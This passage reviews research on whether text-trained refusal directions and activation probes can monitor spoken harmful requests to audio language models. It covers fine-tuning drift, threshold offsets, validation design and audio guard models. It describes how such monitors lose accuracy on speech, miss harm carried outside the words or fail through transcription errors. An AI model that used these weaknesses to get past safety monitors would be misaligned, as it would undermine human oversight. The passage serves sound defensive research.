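A refusal direction fitted before a model is fine-tuned may no longer be the one the model relies on afterwards. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction rotated during instruction training in all three text models tested, with the largest shift early on, sometimes within one pass through the data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that the cosine between the refusal directions of original text models and their fine-tuned versions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for a one-billion-parameter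 Llama model and from 0.71 to 0.98 for a small Qwen model. Some versions became less safe even though the direction had hardly moved, so measuring the angle cannot replace testing refusals.

A refusal direction from before fine-tuning can still be useful for steering afterward. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer where a refusal direction is easiest to find. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on medical data, building the original model's direction into the new layer reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%.

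Probes need checking too. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that LoRA training lowered the AUROC of existing text-model probes by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. After any update to an audio model's backbone, a developer should refit the direction or probe and test it on harmful and harmless requests, both typed and spoken. Foo and Lee's transfer result applies to the released weights of Qwen2.5-Omni, so transfer would need to be measured again in a fine-tuned copy.

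## Text-trained probes as monitors of spoken requests

Developers can also use a model's activations to monitor requests without changing the model's behavior. They train a probe, a small classifier that scores each request for harm, and flag requests that score above a threshold. Probes can work well on typed prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks for small probes that read the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that are flagged with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

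Typed prompts are much easier to collect and label than recordings, so a probe trained on text would save developers a lot of work if it also worked on speech. The probe only has to detect a signal in the model's activations, even if that signal doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

### The missing test and the nearest evidence

To test this directly, researchers would train a probe on an audio language model's activations for typed harmful and benign prompts, then run it on spoken requests without retraining. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test for harmful requests.

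Foo and Lee came close to testing a text-trained probe on spoken requests. They removed a text-fitted direction while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech, but this measures the direction's effect on refusal, not how well it separates harmful from benign recordings. They report an AUROC of at least 0.997 on speech, but only for directions fitted on speech. They report none for the text-fitted direction, though they could have computed it by projecting the same recordings onto that direction.

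A guard model, fine-tuned only to judge whether content is harmful, provides indirect evidence. *OmniGuard: Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the *OMNIGUARD* of Verma and colleagues, trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to judge text, images, video and audio. A version trained without audio averaged an F1 of 65.1 on two audio benchmarks, compared with 65.8 for the version trained on everything and 54.8 for the unmodified model. What the model learned about harm from other inputs therefore carried over almost completely to audio. Leaving out text instead made the model worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts.

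But this training changed all of the model's weights and included images and video. A probe does not change the model, so it can use only what the activations already contain.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, transferred probes between text and audio in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, though for emotion rather than refusal. They trained a linear probe to distinguish anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness in one kind of input, then applied it unchanged to another. All six transfers between text, audio and images beat the 20% accuracy expected from guessing, and a probe trained on audio reached 55.8% on text. Transfer was strongest towards text, so probes did less well from text to audio, the direction used when a text-trained probe monitors speech.

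Probes for harm may transfer from text to speech better than probes for emotion, because a request for malware uses the same words whether typed or spoken, while a speaker can convey sadness through the voice alone. Still, in the emotion results, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points when a probe moved between two sources of written text, and by another 26.1 points when the kind of input changed.

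The emotion probes also relied on rescaled activations. A few large components common to all emotions hid the differences between them, so a simple classifier that chose the nearest average was right only 24% to 40% of the time. Rescaling raised its accuracy to more than 90%. The researchers computed this rescaling from the training input alone. A text-trained speech monitor would have to compute its rescaling from typed prompts, which will fit speech activations poorly if their average or spread is different.

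A result from vision also suggests caution. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found that in layers 9 to 20 of LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, activations differed clearly between harmful and benign typed requests, but not between requests with harmful and benign images. A text-trained probe on those layers might miss harmful images altogether. However, the paper compared the average similarity of pairs of requests, which can hide a difference along a single direction, and speech is closer to text than images are.

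### A classifier trained on synthetic speech

Verma and colleagues built a harm classifier for spoken requests to LLaMA-Omni, but they trained it on speech. The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units. It takes as input the averaged activations at layer 21, which had the highest U-Score. To make the training data, they converted 2,800 English prompts, half harmful and half benign, to audio with Kokoro, a text-to-speech model.

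The classifier caught 91.14% (about 319) of the 350 harmful spoken questions from *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*. Those recordings are also synthetic, but they come from Google's text-to-speech system, so the classifier can't have relied entirely on features of Kokoro's voice. The table compares the classifier's accuracy on six text benchmarks that the researchers converted to speech with Kokoro with that of two classifiers that received the same requests as English text.

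| Benchmark | Classifier on speech (%) | OMNIGUARD on text (%) | Llama Guard 3 on text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 95.98 | 92.0 | 97.32 |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.42 | 93.3 | 78.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| SaladBench | 94.21 | 90.2 | 67.03 |
| Toxicity Jigsaw | 82.03 | 93.2 | 72.16 |
| AdvBench | 98.85 | 90.0 | 98.07 |

The speech classifier did as well as the text classifiers on most of these sets. This is good evidence that a probe can detect harmful requests in synthetic speech, but it does not show whether a probe trained only on text could do so. The text version of *OMNIGUARD* does not show this either, because it uses activations from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. To test this, the researchers would only need to train the same classifier on LLaMA-Omni's activations for the 2,800 typed prompts and apply it to their existing recordings.

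The results also provide little evidence about false alarms, because most of the benchmarks contain only harmful requests. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Toxicity Jigsaw, a set of online comments, also contains harmless items, and the speech classifier did worst on it, 11 points below the text version. Verma and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for audio.

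LLaMA-Omni is an interesting choice because Foo and Lee excluded it from their experiments for refusing so rarely. A probe can apparently detect harmful spoken requests even in a model that seldom refuses them, which is where a monitor would be most useful.

Verma and colleagues tested transfer between languages. They trained the text classifier on about half of 73 languages, including artificial ones such as ciphers. On seven translated benchmarks, its accuracy averaged 81.88% in the languages left out of training, compared with 84.85% across all 73. This shows that a probe can work on a form of input missing from its training data, though speech may differ from text in ways that languages do not differ from each other.

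### When a threshold fails on speech

An invented example shows how much an offset or a loss of separation in speech could reduce a monitor's accuracy. Suppose typed benign requests score 0 on average and typed harmful ones score 4, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2, halfway between the averages, catches 97.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2.3% of benign ones.

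When both groups have the same spread, the AUROC depends only on d′, the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2. With d′ = 4, the AUROC is 0.998. The table shows how these figures could change when users speak the same requests.

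| Scores | Harmful average | Benign average | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 4 | 0 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Speech lowers every score by 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 50% | Under 0.01% | 0.998 |
| Speech raises every score by 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Over 99.99% | 50% | 0.998 |
| Speech halves the separation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.921 |
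| Halved separation, new threshold | 2 | 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.921 |

If speech lowers every score by 2, the monitor misses half of the harmful requests, even though it still ranks all requests in the same order. Re-centring fixes this completely. The developer measures the average score of benign recordings, finds that it is −2 instead of 0, and adds 2 to every spoken request's score. With only 100 recordings, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.1, and an error of that size would leave detection between about 97.1% and 98.2%.

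Halving the separation also cuts detection to 50%, but re-centring can't fix it. The benign average is still 0, so a developer who checked only benign recordings would find nothing wrong. Moving the threshold to the new midpoint raises detection to 84.1% but produces about seven times as many false alarms. Developers therefore need harmful recordings as well as benign ones to tell the two problems apart.

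Lost separation matters even more when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests will include about 1,000 harmful ones. The original text monitor would catch about 977 of these, but it would also raise about 22,700 false alarms. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of benign requests, a developer would have to raise the threshold to about 3.09. The monitor would then catch 82% of harmful typed requests, but only 14% of harmful spoken ones if speech had halved the separation.

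A monitor may need a separate threshold for each kind of input. *SALLIE* (2026), a study of text and image monitoring, notes that an earlier detector, HiddenDetect, uses default thresholds of 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

### Probes moved from one text model to another

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) shows how a probe's rankings can stay accurate after a change to a text model that makes its thresholds unreliable. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, before any chat training, using XSTest, a dataset whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models built from the same base, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

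The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the later models, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On an independent set of prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

If each group were equally spread in every direction, the cosine of the angle would give the share of the separation that a probe keeps. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that do not affect the probe's score. Directions fitted to unrelated properties, such as a prompt's length, rotated by similar amounts, so the safety direction's rotation was not unusual.

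The 40-degree angle that Foo and Lee measured between text-fitted and audio-fitted directions is slightly larger. By the same rule, a text-trained probe would keep about 76% of the separation in speech. If the full separation is 4 standard deviations, the AUROC would still be about 0.98. A 40-degree rotation is therefore no reason to expect a text-trained probe to fail on speech, though the rule does not account for offsets.

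The thresholds did much worse. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, then applied it to toxic prompts from OR-Bench. Tsatsos also counted how many benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts caught at the XSTest threshold | Benign prompts flagged at the default threshold |
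|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 19% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 34% | 29% |

A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on one set caught no more than 34% on the other. Overfitting may explain some of this drop, since these probes have thousands of weights and Tsatsos trained them on only 450 XSTest prompts. Their AUROC also fell, meaning they separated safe from unsafe prompts less well, so a new threshold alone would not restore their performance.

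The probes raised false alarms mainly on benign prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. When Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. Their AUROC barely changed, so the increase looks much like the upward offset in the invented example.

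None of these experiments involved sound. Tsatsos changed the model's weights and kept the form of the requests the same, whereas moving a probe from text to speech changes the form of the request and leaves the weights alone. The study is still useful here because it shows that a developer cannot tell from a small rotation or a stable AUROC whether an old threshold will work.

### How to validate a text-trained probe on speech

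A fair test would use the same requests in text and speech, so that a difference in scores could not come from the choice of requests. The paired unsafe prompts that Aloufi and colleagues used are a useful model for the harmful half. The researchers dropped requests that the models had misheard, but the test should report results for these separately, because a monitor in use will encounter them too.

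The benign requests should have the same grammatical form as the harmful ones, which they did not in Foo and Lee's data. A command to write malware should be paired with a benign command, preferably one that also mentions malware. The training data should also leave out whole categories of harm, as it did in Foo and Lee's main ablation tests.

Even carefully chosen prompts can contain verbal clues, so Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that received only the text of each prompt. On XSTest, the classifier's AUROC was 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. Tsatsos also cites *False Sense of Security* (2026), which found that simple word-count classifiers matched probes for malicious prompts and that both failed on new kinds of data. The equivalent check for speech would be to train a word-based classifier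 on the typed prompts and run it on transcripts of the recordings.

The test also has to specify where the probe reads the activations. The safest choice is the last template token, which typed and spoken requests share. Averaging over positions is harder to transfer to speech. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages a probe's scores over successive tokens of a model's output so that one unusual token does not trigger an alarm. A window of sixteen tokens could cover a whole typed request, but in Qwen2.5-Omni sixteen audio vectors cover about two-thirds of a second, perhaps two words. Speech would therefore need a longer window.

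Running the probe on the model's written reply might avoid part of the problem, since the reply is text even when the request was spoken. But the reply's activations still depend on the audio through attention, so this would need testing too.

Testing on synthetic voices alone is not enough for validation. Zhu, Wen and colleagues' guard model had an F1 of 87.8 on synthetic speech made from written prompts but only 43.7 on MuTox, a set of natural speech labelled for toxic language. This gap exaggerates the effect of human voices, because MuTox's labels mark whether speech is toxic rather than whether a request is harmful, and F1 also depends on how common harmful items are. A cleaner comparison would have people with different accents record the same requests that the synthesiser reads, with separate results for each accent.

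Savoldi and colleagues paired typed requests with silence or noise. Running a text-trained probe on these pairs would show whether audio without speech shifts its scores. The researchers also used software to find recordings with no detectable speech and removed 32 of them. Without this check, a monitor could appear to miss harmful requests that the microphone had never picked up.

The developer should set the new centre using benign recordings from one group of speakers, fix the threshold, and then measure detection and false alarms on other speakers and requests. Choosing the threshold on the test recordings would make the monitor look better than it is. If re-centring does not restore detection, the developer could retrain the probe with some labelled speech. For text, Verma and colleagues found that fewer than five examples of harmful requests disguised as code raised their classifier's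 accuracy from about 50% to nearly 100%, but nobody has shown that so few would be enough for speech.

False alarms deserve as much attention as missed requests. A developer who finds none in 300 benign recordings can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean thousands of false alarms in a million requests. The benign set should include both everyday requests and ones that sound harmful. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built difficult benign examples from news reports, discussions of history and safety training. A text-trained probe would probably flag many of the legitimate spoken requests in *AOR-Bench*.

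### Transcripts and separate guard models

Transcribing the request and then running a text classifier avoids much of the threshold problem, because the classifier still receives text. Developers can also use this method with closed models, whose activations they can't read. The main risk is a transcription error that removes or changes the harmful words. A probe may do no better, since a model that misrecognises a request may not represent its harm either, and in Billa's tests noise hurt audio models more than it hurt transcription.

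*Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) used Whisper and OpenAI's moderation service to check harmful speech that attackers had made text-to-speech systems produce. The combination caught at least 66% of the recordings for every attack method. This is lower than the detection rates that Verma and colleagues report, but the recordings came from attacks on speech generators, not requests to an assistant.

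A separate audio guard model can process sound directly. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason in writing before judging a request. The larger model had an average F1 of 86.0 on five audio benchmarks, with scores ranging from 45.4 on MuTox to 100 on AdvBench. The AdvBench score again does not measure false alarms. Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general model without this training, averaged 83.6.

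The published figures come from different recordings and measures, so the table below cannot rank the methods by accuracy.

| Monitor | Result on audio | Extra work for each request | Harm outside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on typed prompts | No published test | A small calculation on existing activations | Unlikely to detect it |
| Verma and colleagues' probe, trained on synthetic speech | 82.03% to 98.85% accuracy on six converted benchmarks | The same small calculation | Not tested |
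| Whisper and OpenAI's moderation service | At least 66% of harmful synthetic speech caught | Transcription, then a text check | Lost in the transcript |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion parameters | Average F1 of 86.0 | A second model writes about 177 tokens | Can use the sound |
| AudioGuard | 15% higher accuracy than Gemini 3 | Sound detection, transcription and a text check | Designed to detect some kinds |

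A probe's main advantage is speed, because the audio model has already computed the activations. Verma and colleagues timed their text classifier on AdvBench at 0.04 seconds, apparently for all 520 prompts, compared with 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. That is about a sixth of a second per prompt for Llama Guard 3, which many products could tolerate. Writing an explanation takes longer. At 100 tokens a second, *GuardReasoner-Omni* would need about 1.8 seconds for each verdict, even after training that rewarded brevity shortened its explanations from about 280 tokens to about 180.

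Probes and transcripts are both weak when the harm is not in the words, as in the second tier of *VoxSafeBench*. Even if an audio model represents the speaker's age, training a probe on text would not teach it to use that information. Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue that transcription also discards hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. However, their low score on MuTox suggests that access to the sound does not guarantee good judgement.

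*AudioGuard* handles words and sound separately. One part detects features such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or sounds of distress. Another transcribes the speech and checks the text. The system then combines their scores according to the rules for a particular use, so it can, for example, block sexual content in a child's voice. Kang and colleagues report 15% higher accuracy than Gemini 3 with about half the delay. However, they limited the unsafe examples in their own benchmark to those that ordinary transcript moderation had not flagged, so results on it would understate how well transcript checks work on plain harmful requests.

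A text-trained probe could replace the transcript check in a system like this if it passed validation on speech. This would save transcription time, and the sound detector would still cover voices and noises that the probe was not trained to classify.
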